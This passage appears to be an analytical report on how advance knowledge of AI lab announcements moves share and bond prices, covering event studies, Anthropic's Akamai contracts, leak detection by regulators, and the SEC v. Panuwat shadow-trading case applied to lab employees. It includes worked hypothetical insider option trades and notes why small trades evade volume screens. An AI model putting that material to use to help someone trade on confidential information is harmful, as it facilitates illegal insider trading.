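Three weeks later, investors reacted the same day. On Monday 23 February, Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. IBM shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest daily drop since October 2000 (Daily Sabah, *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock*). A trader who had shorted $100,000 of IBM shares at Friday's close would have gained $13,200 by Monday's close.

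*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reports an event study of this announcement and two others. The sample had 31 companies: eight vendors that maintain and upgrade old systems, such as IBM and Accenture; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems; and seven software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, as the benchmark. Gong centred the window on Tuesday 24 February, the day after IBM's fall. From Monday to Wednesday, the vendors' shares did 6.39% worse than expected. Without Monday, the shortfall was only 0.92%.

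These two figures give a direct estimate of the value of a day's notice. A trader who shorted $100,000 of the eight vendors at Friday's close, and hedged with the benchmark companies, would have made about $6,390. A trader who opened the same position at Monday's close would have made $920. IBM accounts for only about a third of the difference, so the other vendors fell heavily too.

The study compares vendors' returns with those of software companies, so it does not measure the fall in software shares as a whole. If Microsoft and IBM had both fallen 10% on the same news, the method could have recorded almost no abnormal return for IBM. Gong calls the study exploratory because it covers eight vendors and one main date.

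### Why the average is small when single episodes are large

The average is small partly because most releases surprise investors very little. Suppose a new model would add 5% to a company's value, and investors think there is a 90% chance that it will come out this week. The share price then already includes about 4.5%, so the release adds only the remaining 0.5%. If the lab postpones the model, the price falls by 4.5%. In this example, secretly knowing about a delay is worth nine times as much as knowing that the release is on schedule.

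The average return can also be small even when a few releases produce large returns. If a trade earns 0.2% on each of nine releases and 9% on a tenth, the average is 1.08%. A trader who knows only a release's date doesn't know whether it will be the one that earns 9%. Borri and colleagues also spread each position over hundreds of companies, so a 14% fall in the shares of one publisher of legal databases hardly affects their result.

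Release calendars also miss some of the largest reactions. The three-day window for R1 closed on 22 January 2025, before the Nvidia crash, which only the longer window captured. Anthropic's plug-ins and its COBOL post are not in the calendar because they were not model releases. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, is in the calendar, but its three-day window began on Wednesday, the day after the software crash, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, treated the release and the crash as parts of one story.

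An insider who knows what a lab will announce still has to guess how investors will react. An employee who read the draft of Anthropic's COBOL post would have found little in it to suggest that IBM's shares were about to have their worst day in 25 years. Anthropic had already advertised Claude for modernising old financial systems in an August 2025 webinar. Fortune (2026), which described the reaction as panic, pointed out that IBM itself sold AI tools for updating COBOL.

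Betting on the companies that seemed likely to benefit would have lost money. Banks run a lot of COBOL and should gain if updating it becomes cheaper, but Gong found that banks, insurers and payment companies did 2.61% worse than the benchmark over the same three days. They did 3.06% worse when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs on 5 March, while the service vendors barely moved. A score based on how often companies' filings mentioned COBOL, mainframes and related terms also did not reliably predict which companies' shares fell in February.

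Buying Nvidia shares before each major release, the most obvious trade, would not have reliably made money. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found no clear reaction in either Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around 30 release dates.

### What government bonds suggest about investors' beliefs

Share prices reflect who will profit from AI. Government bonds are less direct, but they may reveal whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it to the end, and it falls when the bond's price rises. In a standard model of saving, the real interest rate is approximately

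r = δ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

where δ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless, g is expected growth in consumption, σ² is the uncertainty about that growth, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to kill them, or to provide everything for free. In each case bonds should become less attractive and yields should rise. Greater uncertainty works the other way, because people save more as a precaution.

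In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on some long-term US Treasury bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points) around major AI model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. The paper covers releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

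The windows in this study overlap heavily. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, one day after xAI's Grok 4.1 and four trading days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so a simple average would count the same days three times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every nearby release. This works properly only if releases have similar effects that can be added together, and they concede that it is an imperfect solution.

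They also drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often these produced an equally large change, rather than relying on an ordinary t-test. For ten-year Treasuries, over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, this happened less than 1% of the time. Correcting for having tested many kinds of bonds raised the figure to about 4%. With a window twice as long, it was 13%, which is weak evidence.

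The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The 13 releases after which they expected it later had no clear effect. This fits with investors responding to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the simplest prediction.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 24 of closed models. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell 13 to 18 basis points from 15 days before a closed release to 15 trading days after it, and rose 11 to 15 basis points over the same window around an open release. Across all 47 releases, the average change was close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi studied almost entirely closed models, so their main result may not hold for AI releases in general.

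The two papers disagree about the forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, nor between stronger and weaker models. A researcher can divide a sample of 30 to 47 events in many ways, and some divisions will show a gap by chance. The fall after closed releases held up better in Björkegren's checks than the rise after open ones, which was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend.

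The meaning of the fall in yields is even less clear. If γ is 2, the formula implies that the average change per release corresponds to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of catastrophe or abundance. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points of annual growth or 3 points of yearly probability. Investors are unlikely to have become so pessimistic about growth during an AI boom.

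Other explanations are more plausible. The gains may go mostly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of them and so push up bond prices. Or the people who set bond prices may expect AI to reduce their own wages even as the economy grows. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields are bad news for growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, they argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default did not clearly change around the releases, which is some evidence against this.

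A trader does not need to know which explanation is right. The price of a 30-year Treasury bond rises roughly 16% for each percentage point its yield falls, so a drop of 15 basis points would earn about $2,400 on $100,000. With futures, which require only a small deposit, the trader could hold $1 million of bonds and expect to make about $24,000. However, 30-year yields often move 30 basis points or more in six weeks for other reasons. The trade would have lost money about a third of the time, with swings of around $50,000 on the larger position. The trader would also have had to know three weeks in advance that a closed model was coming.

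### Prices that moved before the release

Share prices and bond yields both began to move before the labs announced anything. In the share study, the abnormal return was 1.089% over the three days starting the day before the release, and 0.675% when that first day was excluded, so more than a third of the gain came before release day. Bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

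Some outsiders had access that early. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and that the US and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release. Information also reaches the public in less formal ways. Björkegren points out that prediction-market odds of a GPT-5 release began to rise four days before OpenAI released it, and that news of the model's quality had been trickling out for months.

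Insider trading would produce early price movements like these, but so would rumours, hints from executives and traders who are good at guessing release dates. The share and bond studies don't include records of who traded, so they cannot show which of these caused the movements.

Because of early leaks, the estimates above understate the gain for someone who learns of a release well in advance and overstate it for someone who hears at the last minute. A trader who opened the position at the close on the day before a frontier release would have expected to gain $675 on $100,000, not $1,089. Measured from five days before the release, the unadjusted gain grew to about 3.5%, or $3,500, and levelled off roughly five days after it. The same shares would have earned a small part of that in any two weeks.

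## Anthropic's contracts with Akamai and other public signs of AI progress

An AI lab's order for computers can move a supplier's shares far more than a typical model release does. Akamai's shares rose by at least 20% twice in 2026 because Anthropic decided to rent computers from the company, whose servers deliver websites and video worldwide.

### The contracts of May and September 2026

After US markets closed on Thursday 7 May, Akamai (2026) announced with its quarterly results that a "leading frontier model provider" would spend $1.8 billion on its cloud services over seven years. It did not name the customer. The next day Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that the customer was Anthropic. Both companies declined to comment. LatestLY's *Anthropic Signs USD 1.8 Billion AI Cloud Deal with Akamai Technologies*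 reported that Akamai's shares rose 28% to $149.05 that Friday, while Malik (2026), in *Akamai Stock Posts Best Week Since 2013*, put the gain at 27%.

The contract was small relative to the rise in Akamai's share price. Spread evenly, it would bring in about $257 million a year, less than 6% of the revenue Akamai expected for 2026. The rise added about $4.6 billion to Akamai's market value, two and a half times the contract's total value. Investors were presumably betting that more AI contracts would follow. They also overlooked a forecast for the next quarter that was weaker than analysts had expected.

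Akamai's shares were already up more than 26% on Thursday evening, before Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer (Riley, 2026, *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*). An insider could therefore have profited from knowing that the contract existed, even without knowing the customer's name.

On 24 September Akamai announced a second commitment, this time naming Anthropic. According to the summary of Akamai's SEC filing in Nordqvist's *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal* (2026), Anthropic would pay about $11.6 billion over seven years and could spend up to $9 billion more. According to StockStory's *Akamai (AKAM) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026), the two companies made the deal under an existing master agreement, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account of the May contract.

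This commitment was more than six times as large as the first, but Akamai's shares rose less. They gained 22% in the evening, according to KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, but the gain had shrunk to 15% before the market opened the next day. Investors had probably come to expect such a deal since May. The contract was also expensive to fulfil. Akamai estimated that it would have to spend $5.5 billion on equipment, and it expected to begin service only in late 2027. *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal* (Moadel, 2026) noted that shares in two other cloud companies, CoreWeave and Cloudflare, also edged up.

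Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant, which works like a long-lasting call option that the company itself issues. It lets Anthropic buy up to about 7.7 million shares, or 5% of the company, at $111.33 each. The right to about 2% comes with the $11.6 billion commitment, and each further $3 billion that Anthropic commits adds roughly 1%. If Anthropic earns the whole warrant, it will gain about $77 million for every $10 that the share price is above $111.33. A lab that is a large enough customer can ask its supplier for shares, whereas Hirshleifer's inventor had to trade in secret to profit from price changes. Anthropic deceived nobody, since Akamai agreed to the warrant and disclosed it.

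### OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and AMD

OpenAI's orders had moved the share prices of much larger companies the year before. On 9 September 2025 the software and cloud company Oracle said that customers had signed contracts for $455 billion of future revenue, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its shares rose 36% the next day, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of the total. On 6 October AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, announced that OpenAI would buy enough of its chips to use six gigawatts of power, and AMD's shares rose 24%.

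AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600.

Not all of these gains lasted. Investors worried about how much Oracle was borrowing and whether OpenAI could pay. By the end of November 2025, Oracle's shares were below their price before the September announcement, so an insider who had bought at that price would have had to sell quickly to make a profit.

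### Who hears about a contract early

The people who plan the lab's computing know about a contract first, followed by finance staff, lawyers, executives and usually the board. People in the same roles at the supplier also know, as do the engineers who check that it can deliver and the people who write the press release. Barchart reported that Akamai's chief executive, Tom Leighton, refused to give details of the May contract even after announcing it, citing confidentiality.

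Lenders often learn about a contract early because the supplier needs money to build. On 18 May Akamai disclosed that its lenders had agreed to let it carry more debt relative to its earnings, and that it planned to sell two sets of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares), worth $1.3 billion each, according to Boardroom Alpha. Banks that negotiate a change to a debt limit normally see forecasts that the public does not. Whether Akamai's lenders knew about the May contract before 7 May is not public.

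Parts suppliers can infer a lot about a buyer's plans from an order. For the September contract, Akamai authorised the electronics manufacturer Jabil to buy about $1.7 billion of memory chips. Any memory maker asked to quote for a share of that would learn that someone was planning a very large project, even if nobody mentioned Anthropic. The memory maker Micron has a supply agreement with Anthropic and has invested in the lab, so it could learn of Anthropic's plans as a supplier or as a shareholder.

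An Akamai employee who bought Akamai shares before the announcement would fall under the classical theory of insider trading. A case against staff at Anthropic, Jabil or a bank would more likely rest on the misappropriation theory.

### What outsiders can work out legally

Outsiders can look for the same information in public sources and trade on what they find. These sources reveal more about how much computing power a lab is buying than about how good its next model will be.

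Computing orders show how much use a lab expects. Riley reported that in July 2026 Anthropic signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a data center in Kentucky owned by TeraWulf. If each AI chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is enough for 200,000 to 270,000 chips. The type of hardware can also show what kind of use a lab expects. Akamai's September contract is for central processors, the ordinary chips on which AI agents run code and operate other software, so Anthropic probably expects heavy use of its agents. But a lab may order computers to serve existing customers, and outsiders can be wrong about whose order it is. When Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order for AI chips from an unnamed customer in September 2025, news reports identified the customer as OpenAI, but Broadcom's chief executive said in December that it was Anthropic.

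Company filings sometimes reveal a contract months before investors take it seriously. On 30 June 2025, Oracle disclosed that one unnamed customer would bring it more than $30 billion a year starting in its 2028 financial year. Oracle's shares rose about 4%. An investor who bought at the end of that day and sold after the shares jumped in September would have made about 50%, but one who held until the end of November would have lost money. A filing shows what a customer has promised to buy, but the customer may not be able to pay.

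Hiring can show which jobs a lab wants its AI to learn. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models, the spreadsheets that junior bankers spend much of their time on. A trader could have taken this as a warning about companies that sell financial software. However, the AI might not master the skill, or might master it only after the trader's options expire.

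The prices of private lab shares reflect the opinions of people who may have seen a lab's accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the spring. The increase is stronger evidence about revenue and investors' enthusiasm than about any particular model. Prices can also be badly distorted when few shares are for sale. Destiny Tech100, a listed fund that held stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, briefly traded above $100 a share in April 2024, though it had most recently valued its holdings at about $5 a share.

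Public leaderboards give the most direct view of an unreleased model. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and labs sometimes enter new models under false names. In late April 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4o and confirmed that it had been testing versions of the model on the site. Anyone could have tried the model in the meantime and used the result to bet on a release. But the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public gets. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place ranking for Llama 4 Maverick that came from a version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

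A customer with confidential early access to a model might recognise it on the leaderboard because of that access. The model's identity would still be a secret that the customer may have promised to keep.

### Price rises and option purchases before an announcement

Investigators who suspect a leak first look for an unusual price rise in the days before the announcement, after adjusting for general market movements as in an event study. They then check for unusual purchases of options, especially call options that expire soon and have a strike price well above the share price. These options are cheap because they usually expire worthless, so they suit a buyer who expects the share price to jump within days.

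Akamai's shares closed at about $117 before the May announcement. If a call with a strike price of $125, expiring the following week, had cost $2 per share, an insider with $10,000 could have bought calls on 5,000 shares. At a share price of $149, the calls would have been worth at least $24 per share, or $120,000 in total, for a profit of $110,000. Buying $10,000 of shares instead would have made about $2,800.

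Next, investigators ask brokers who made the trades. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, can also ask the company who knew about the deal and when. It can then send the company a list of traders' names to see whether anyone there recognises them. If someone does, investigators look at phone records, messages and bank transfers.

The SEC's case over the food company Heinz shows how this can work. The day before Heinz announced its sale in February 2013, someone used a Swiss account to buy about $90,000 of call options, which gained about $1.8 million. The SEC had the account frozen within days, before it knew who the trader was. Two Brazilian brothers later agreed to pay almost $5 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the allegations. The trade got the SEC's attention, but to make its case the SEC also alleged that one brother had received confidential information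 about the deal and tipped off the other.

Akamai's shares also rose before the May announcement. Malik reported a gain of 42% for the week. Since the shares rose 27% on Friday, they must have risen about 12% from Monday to Thursday. A leak could explain this, but so could public news. Anthropic had just agreed to rent computers from SpaceX, and its chief executive said that week that it was looking for more as quickly as possible. In March, Akamai had published details of a $200 million contract with a large technology company for thousands of Nvidia chips. The shares are also volatile. StockStory counted 25 moves of more than 5% in the year to September 2026.

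The options evidence is weaker still. MarketBeat, in a roundup that also covered the contract, listed purchases of about 21,136 Akamai calls, 173% more than usual. These would interest an investigator if traders made them on Thursday afternoon, but by Friday traders would only have been reacting to the news. Even Thursday purchases could be innocent, because Akamai had announced the date of its results a month earlier and traders often buy options before results. Before an earlier earnings report, TipRanks reported option volume at 5.3 times its normal level, compared with about 2.7 times for the call purchases MarketBeat listed.

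False alarms are also inevitable when regulators watch so many companies. If about 4,000 US companies publish results each quarter and a test for unusual trading wrongly flags one in twenty, it will flag about 200 innocent cases a quarter. But leaks do seem to be common. *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2019) found unusually high option volume before about a quarter of the US takeovers it studied, far more than chance would produce. The SEC had brought cases over fewer than one in twenty of all the takeovers in the study.

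Normal trading volume doesn't prove that nobody traded on inside information, either. MarketBeat's figures imply that traders usually buy about 7,700 Akamai calls. The hypothetical insider with $10,000 would have bought 50 contracts of 100 shares each, less than 1% of the usual number. A search for unusual volume would have missed this trade, even though it would have made $110,000. To find it, investigators would have had to check everyone who traded against a list of people who knew about the contract.

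There is no publicly known investigation of trading ahead of the Akamai, Oracle or AMD contracts. The SEC and FINRA usually keep their inquiries confidential unless they bring a case, so one could be under way.

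## SEC v. Panuwat: trading one company's shares on another's secret

In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. He bought call options on another drug company, Incyte, and made about $120,000. In 2024 a federal jury in California found him liable for insider trading in the SEC's first shadow trading case. The same reasoning could apply to an AI lab employee who trades the shares of a software company or a chipmaker on the lab's confidential information.

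Panuwat appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard his case on 11 June 2026. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, a running list of news about the case, showed no ruling by the end of July.

### Panuwat's trade

Medivation had one successful drug, Xtandi, for prostate cancer. Panuwat joined in 2014 and ran business development, looking for companies that Medivation could buy. In the spring of 2016 the French drugmaker Sanofi offered to buy Medivation for $52.50 a share. Medivation refused, and together with its bankers approached 12 other companies, including Pfizer. The timeline below comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023).

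| 2016 (Pacific time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Panuwat and a few colleagues learn that bids are due on the 19th and that Medivation hopes to announce a sale on the 22nd |
| 18 August, 12:19 pm | The chief executive, David Hung, emails Panuwat and 12 others that Pfizer really wants the deal, wants it that weekend, and at what price |
| 12:26 pm | Panuwat starts buying Incyte call options |
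| 12:59 pm | He stops, a minute before the market closes, with 578 options that cost $116,905 |
| 22 August | Pfizer announces the purchase before the market opens; Incyte closes 7.7% higher |
| 24 August | Panuwat sells 300 of the options |
| September | He sells the rest, for a total profit of $120,031 |

Each option covered 100 shares, so Panuwat had the right to buy 57,800 Incyte shares, at prices of $80, $82.50 and $85. The shares closed at about $76 on the last trading day before the announcement. If the price had stayed there until the options expired, he would have lost everything he paid for them. Instead, he roughly doubled his money. If he had spent the same sum on Incyte shares, he would have gained about $9,000 by the close on 22 August.

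The trade was also easy to spot. At each of the three strike prices, Panuwat's purchases made up between 70% and 84% of the options traded that day. He mostly bought shares and funds, and had bought options like these only twice before.

The SEC sued on 17 August 2021, one day before the five-year limit for seeking a penalty ran out. The trial lasted eight days, and the jury found Panuwat liable on 5 April 2024 (the SEC's *Jury Returns Verdict Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading* (2024)). Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) reported that the jury took a little over two hours. In September Judge William Orrick fined Panuwat $321,197, the legal maximum, and ordered him not to break the securities laws again (Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024)). The fine is three times $107,066,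 which was his profit at prices on the day of the announcement, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap.

The SEC also wanted to ban Panuwat from serving as a director or senior officer of any listed company. The judge refused. Dunshee (2024) quotes the judge as saying that, without a ban, the verdict would not "permanently damage his career". This was a civil case, so the SEC only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. Prosecutors did not bring criminal charges.

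After the verdict, the SEC (2024) called the case "insider trading, pure and simple". That is hard to reconcile with its earlier concession, reported in HSF Kramer's *SEC Secures Jury Verdict in Shadow Insider Trading Trial* (2024), that it knew of no other case in which the secret concerned a third company. The judge knew of none either. In *O'Hagan*, the lawyer's secret was about Pillsbury and he bought Pillsbury shares, whereas Hung's email gave Panuwat no news about Incyte.

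### Why a Medivation secret could be material to Incyte

For Panuwat to be liable, the email had to be material to Incyte's investors, not just Medivation's. When the information concerns a possible merger, courts weigh both how likely the merger is and how much it would matter.

The SEC argued that big drug companies wanted to buy mid-sized companies that already had a cancer drug on the market, and that few were left. If Pfizer paid a high price for Medivation, the SEC reasoned, the companies that had lost out might try to buy Incyte, and investors would bid up Incyte's shares in anticipation.

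Several people had linked Medivation and Incyte before Panuwat traded. A financial analyst wrote in May 2016 that talk of a Medivation takeover made Incyte's shares look attractive. Medivation's finance chief had emailed Panuwat in April about how few companies like theirs remained, naming Incyte as one. Medivation's bankers put the two companies side by side in a chart of cancer drug companies.

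Panuwat replied that the companies sold different drugs for different diseases, and that neither had named the other as a competitor in its annual report. He also pointed out that Incyte's shares had moved by at least 7.7% in a day more than 400 times. Incyte went public in 1993, so that is roughly one trading day in twenty, which makes the rise on 22 August weak evidence on its own. The analyst's report from May is better evidence, because the analyst predicted the direction of the move three months ahead. Judge Orrick left all this to the jury, remarking that a takeover can affect companies that don't compete directly with the target.

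The parties also disputed how much of the email was secret. Newspapers had reported that Medivation might be sold in mid-August, and one story had named five bidders the day before Panuwat traded. But the public did not know that Pfizer wanted to finish the deal that weekend, or at what price. Orrick relied on an earlier ruling that an insider who confirms a rumour can supply nonpublic information, because investors cannot tell which rumours to believe. A lab employee whose model is already the subject of online gossip is in a similar position, because the employee knows whether guesses about its release date are right.

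Panuwat said he didn't remember receiving the email, and that he had bought the options because Incyte looked undervalued. He had earlier testified that he couldn't recall why he made the trade. The judge thought the seven minutes between the email and the first purchase were the SEC's strongest evidence.

### Three possible sources of a duty

The SEC also had to show that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to use the information this way. It offered three sources for that duty, and the judge held that any one of them would be enough.

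Medivation's insider trading policy was the most specific. It covered the company's own securities and those of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte was not on it. The SEC argued that the list only gave examples, and Orrick agreed that the policy's word "including" normally introduces examples. When it brought the charges, the SEC (2021) alleged that the policy expressly forbade trading in any other listed company, which is a little stronger than the policy's actual wording.

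Panuwat had also signed a confidentiality agreement, promising not to use Medivation's confidential information "except for the benefit of the Company". The agreement doesn't mention shares, so there is no list of companies to argue about. If an employee uses confidential information for private profit, it hardly matters which company's shares they buy.

The third source was agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee owes the employer loyalty in handling secrets learned on the job, even without signing anything. The SEC relied on *SEC v. Talbot* (2008), in which a director learned at a board meeting that another company was about to be bought, and bought its shares. The Ninth Circuit found a duty without relying on a written policy or agreement. But Talbot's secret was about the company whose shares he bought, so the case supports the SEC on duty but not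 on materiality.

The jury did not have to choose among these sources, and only the jurors know which one persuaded them. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Insider Trading Case Presents Liability Risk for Employers* pointed out that this leaves employers unsure what the verdict means for them. The verdict's unclear basis also became a problem on appeal.

### The Ninth Circuit argument

On appeal, Panuwat stopped disputing that the news was material and focused on duty. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Novel 'Shadow Trading' Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025) summarises his opening brief as arguing that the policy permitted the trade, so he had no duty to breach and deceived nobody. At the hearing, according to Law360's *Ex-Pharma Exec Fights SEC 'Shadow Trading' Win At 9th Circ*, he added that upholding the verdict would let companies get away with vague policies.

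Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes sceptical questioning of both sides. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording unambiguously favoured Panuwat. He pressed the SEC on what should happen if a written policy allows a trade that the general duty of loyalty would forbid. The SEC answered that the court did not need to decide this.

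Whether an employer's written trading policy overrides its staff's general duty is an awkward question for the SEC. If it does, an employer that writes a narrow list of restricted securities has given its staff permission to trade everything else. Otherwise, staff can follow the policy and still be liable.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat. He complained that the trial judge had kept out testimony about the policy from Medivation's chief executive and outside lawyer. Nguyen replied that the trial judge had only asked the defence to lay the groundwork for that testimony first, and that the defence chose not to. She doubted that the testimony would have helped, since the people who drafted the policy "knew what they were doing". She also asked whether Panuwat had waited too long to argue that the policy overrides the general duty.

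The judges also seemed to differ over what should happen if the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly. Nguyen suggested that the verdict could survive the error if there was any evidence that Medivation and Incyte competed, because the policy's list included competitors. VanDyke said the case would need a new trial if the jury had been offered even one legally wrong basis for its verdict, since nobody can tell which basis it used. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026) also described the judges as divided. Judge Robert Huie, the third panel member, may have the deciding vote.

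Akin Gump expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. That would leave shadow trading open to prosecution, but the SEC might have to prove its case from the policy's wording alone. A ruling that upheld the verdict on the general duty would matter most to AI labs in California, because it would cover their employees whatever their contracts say.

### Three lab employees

In the hypothetical cases below, each employee works for an unlisted lab in California and has signed a confidentiality agreement like Medivation's. The lab's trading policy also has a list similar to Medivation's.

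A product manager at an AI lab owns $60,000 of shares in a listed publisher of legal databases. Three days before the lab releases a tool that reviews contracts, the manager sells them all. The shares then fall 14%, so the manager avoids a loss of $8,400. Insider trading law covers selling shares one already owns just as it covers buying options.

The release is probably material to the publisher. When Anthropic released a similar tool in January 2026, shares in such companies fell by 13% to 20% within two trading days, considerably more than Incyte rose. Since then investors have watched for such products, much as analysts in 2016 watched for the next cancer drug takeover. The case would be much weaker if the release were a routine model update. Borri and colleagues found an average gap of only about 1% over three days between the most and least exposed shares, which a defence lawyer would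 certainly cite.

The confidentiality agreement covers the sale, since the manager used the lab's secret for private gain. The policy probably covers it too, because the new tool makes the publisher the lab's competitor. But suppose the manager had instead sold shares in a temp agency that supplies law firms with clerks. The agency is not a competitor, customer or supplier of the lab, so on VanDyke's reading of Medivation's policy the manager might not be liable.

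The manager could not escape liability by arguing that the lab has no publicly traded shares. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a Wall Street Journal reporter told friends what his column would say before it was published, and they traded on it. The Journal was not buying or selling the shares either, but the Supreme Court split evenly, which left the securities convictions in place.

Suppose a finance analyst at an AI lab sees the lab's plan to buy $12 billion of chips from a company with annual sales of $30 billion, and then buys the chipmaker's shares. The order equals 40% of the chipmaker's annual sales, so it is obviously material. If the supplier were Nvidia, which took in $82 billion in one quarter of 2026, the same order would be less than 4% of its annual sales, and the analyst would have a decent defence.

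The analyst might argue that the plan was only a draft and could change. Courts would then consider both how likely the order was and how much it would move the share price. If it had a one in four chance of going ahead and would raise the price by 20%, knowing about it would be worth about 5%, which a jury could well find important. Panuwat made a similar argument, pointing out that two more rounds of bidding followed his trade. Orrick answered that merger talks can be material long before anyone signs.

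Duty is easier to prove here than in the other examples. The chipmaker is a supplier, so the list covers it even on Panuwat's narrow reading. The SEC would not need its new theory of materiality either, because an order is news about the chipmaker's own sales. The case would look much like *O'Hagan*, with the lab in place of Grand Metropolitan.

**Buying an index fund.** A researcher sees that an unreleased model has done far better than expected on a test, and puts $50,000 into an S&P 500 index fund. If the news lifts a company that makes up 0.1% of the index by 15%, the researcher gains $7.50. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 around 30 model releases. The researcher has used the lab's secret for private gain, arguably in breach of the confidentiality agreement, but has very probably not committed insider trading, because the information was not material to the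 fund.

This has limits. If Nvidia made up 7% of the index, a repeat of its 17% fall in January 2025 would take about 1.2% off the fund, before counting any other shares that fell with it. A fund of chip companies is riskier. If one chipmaker makes up a fifth of the fund and jumps 24%, as AMD did after its deal with OpenAI, the fund gains almost 5%. If a lab privately had a system that could do most office work, that would be material to nearly every company in the index.

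Under *O'Hagan*, the employee in each of the three examples could have avoided the problem by telling the lab exactly what they planned to do and why, and getting its permission. Few labs would agree to the first two trades.

### How common shadow trading is

The term "shadow trading" comes from Mehta, Reeb and Zhao, who published *Shadow Trading* in *The Accounting Review* in 2021. They studied trading in the shares of a company's business partners and competitors while the company had important unreleased news. They used standard measures of informed trading, which look for patterns that tend to appear when some traders know more than others, such as lopsided buying or selling. Informed trading in the connected companies rose before the news came out.

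Mondaq's *District Court Views Shadow Trading to Be Within the Misappropriation Standard* quotes the researchers' description of shadow trading as something insiders can use "to circumvent insider trading regulations and SEC scrutiny". The trading pattern fits that description, but the researchers could not see who placed the trades. Some of the traders may have been analysts who guessed the news by studying the whole industry. Others may have had a source inside the connected company, which would make their trades ordinary insider trading. The study gives good reason to think shadow trading is not limited to a single case, but it does not show how many insiders do it.

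A similar study of AI labs would be harder. The researchers would have to decide which companies a lab's news affects, which is not always obvious beforehand, as IBM's fall in February 2026 showed. Medivation, in contrast, belonged to a small group of similar companies that bankers had already listed in a chart.

### Arguments over a ban

Ian Ayres and Joseph Bankman had described the practice 20 years earlier in *Substitutes for Insider Trading* (2001). They argued that if the law stops insiders from trading their own company's shares, insiders have a reason to trade the shares of its rivals, suppliers and customers instead. A ban that covers only the company's own shares therefore shifts some of the trading to those other companies, which is an argument for treating both kinds of trading alike. Staff at an unlisted lab have almost nothing to trade except other companies' shares.

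The case for a ban also follows from the idea that insider trading is theft. If the secret belongs to the employer, an employee who uses it to buy another company's shares has still stolen it. Employees who make such trades may also do their jobs worse. For example, a product manager who has shorted a software company has a reason to release a tool before it is ready.

Medivation's loss is harder to identify. The company could still use the information after Panuwat's purchases, and the Pfizer deal went ahead. The risk to an employer is that other traders notice such purchases and infer the secret. Someone who saw one buyer taking most of the day's Incyte options might have guessed that a takeover was coming. Similarly, a burst of buying in put options on legal publishers could alert a lab's rivals to its next product.

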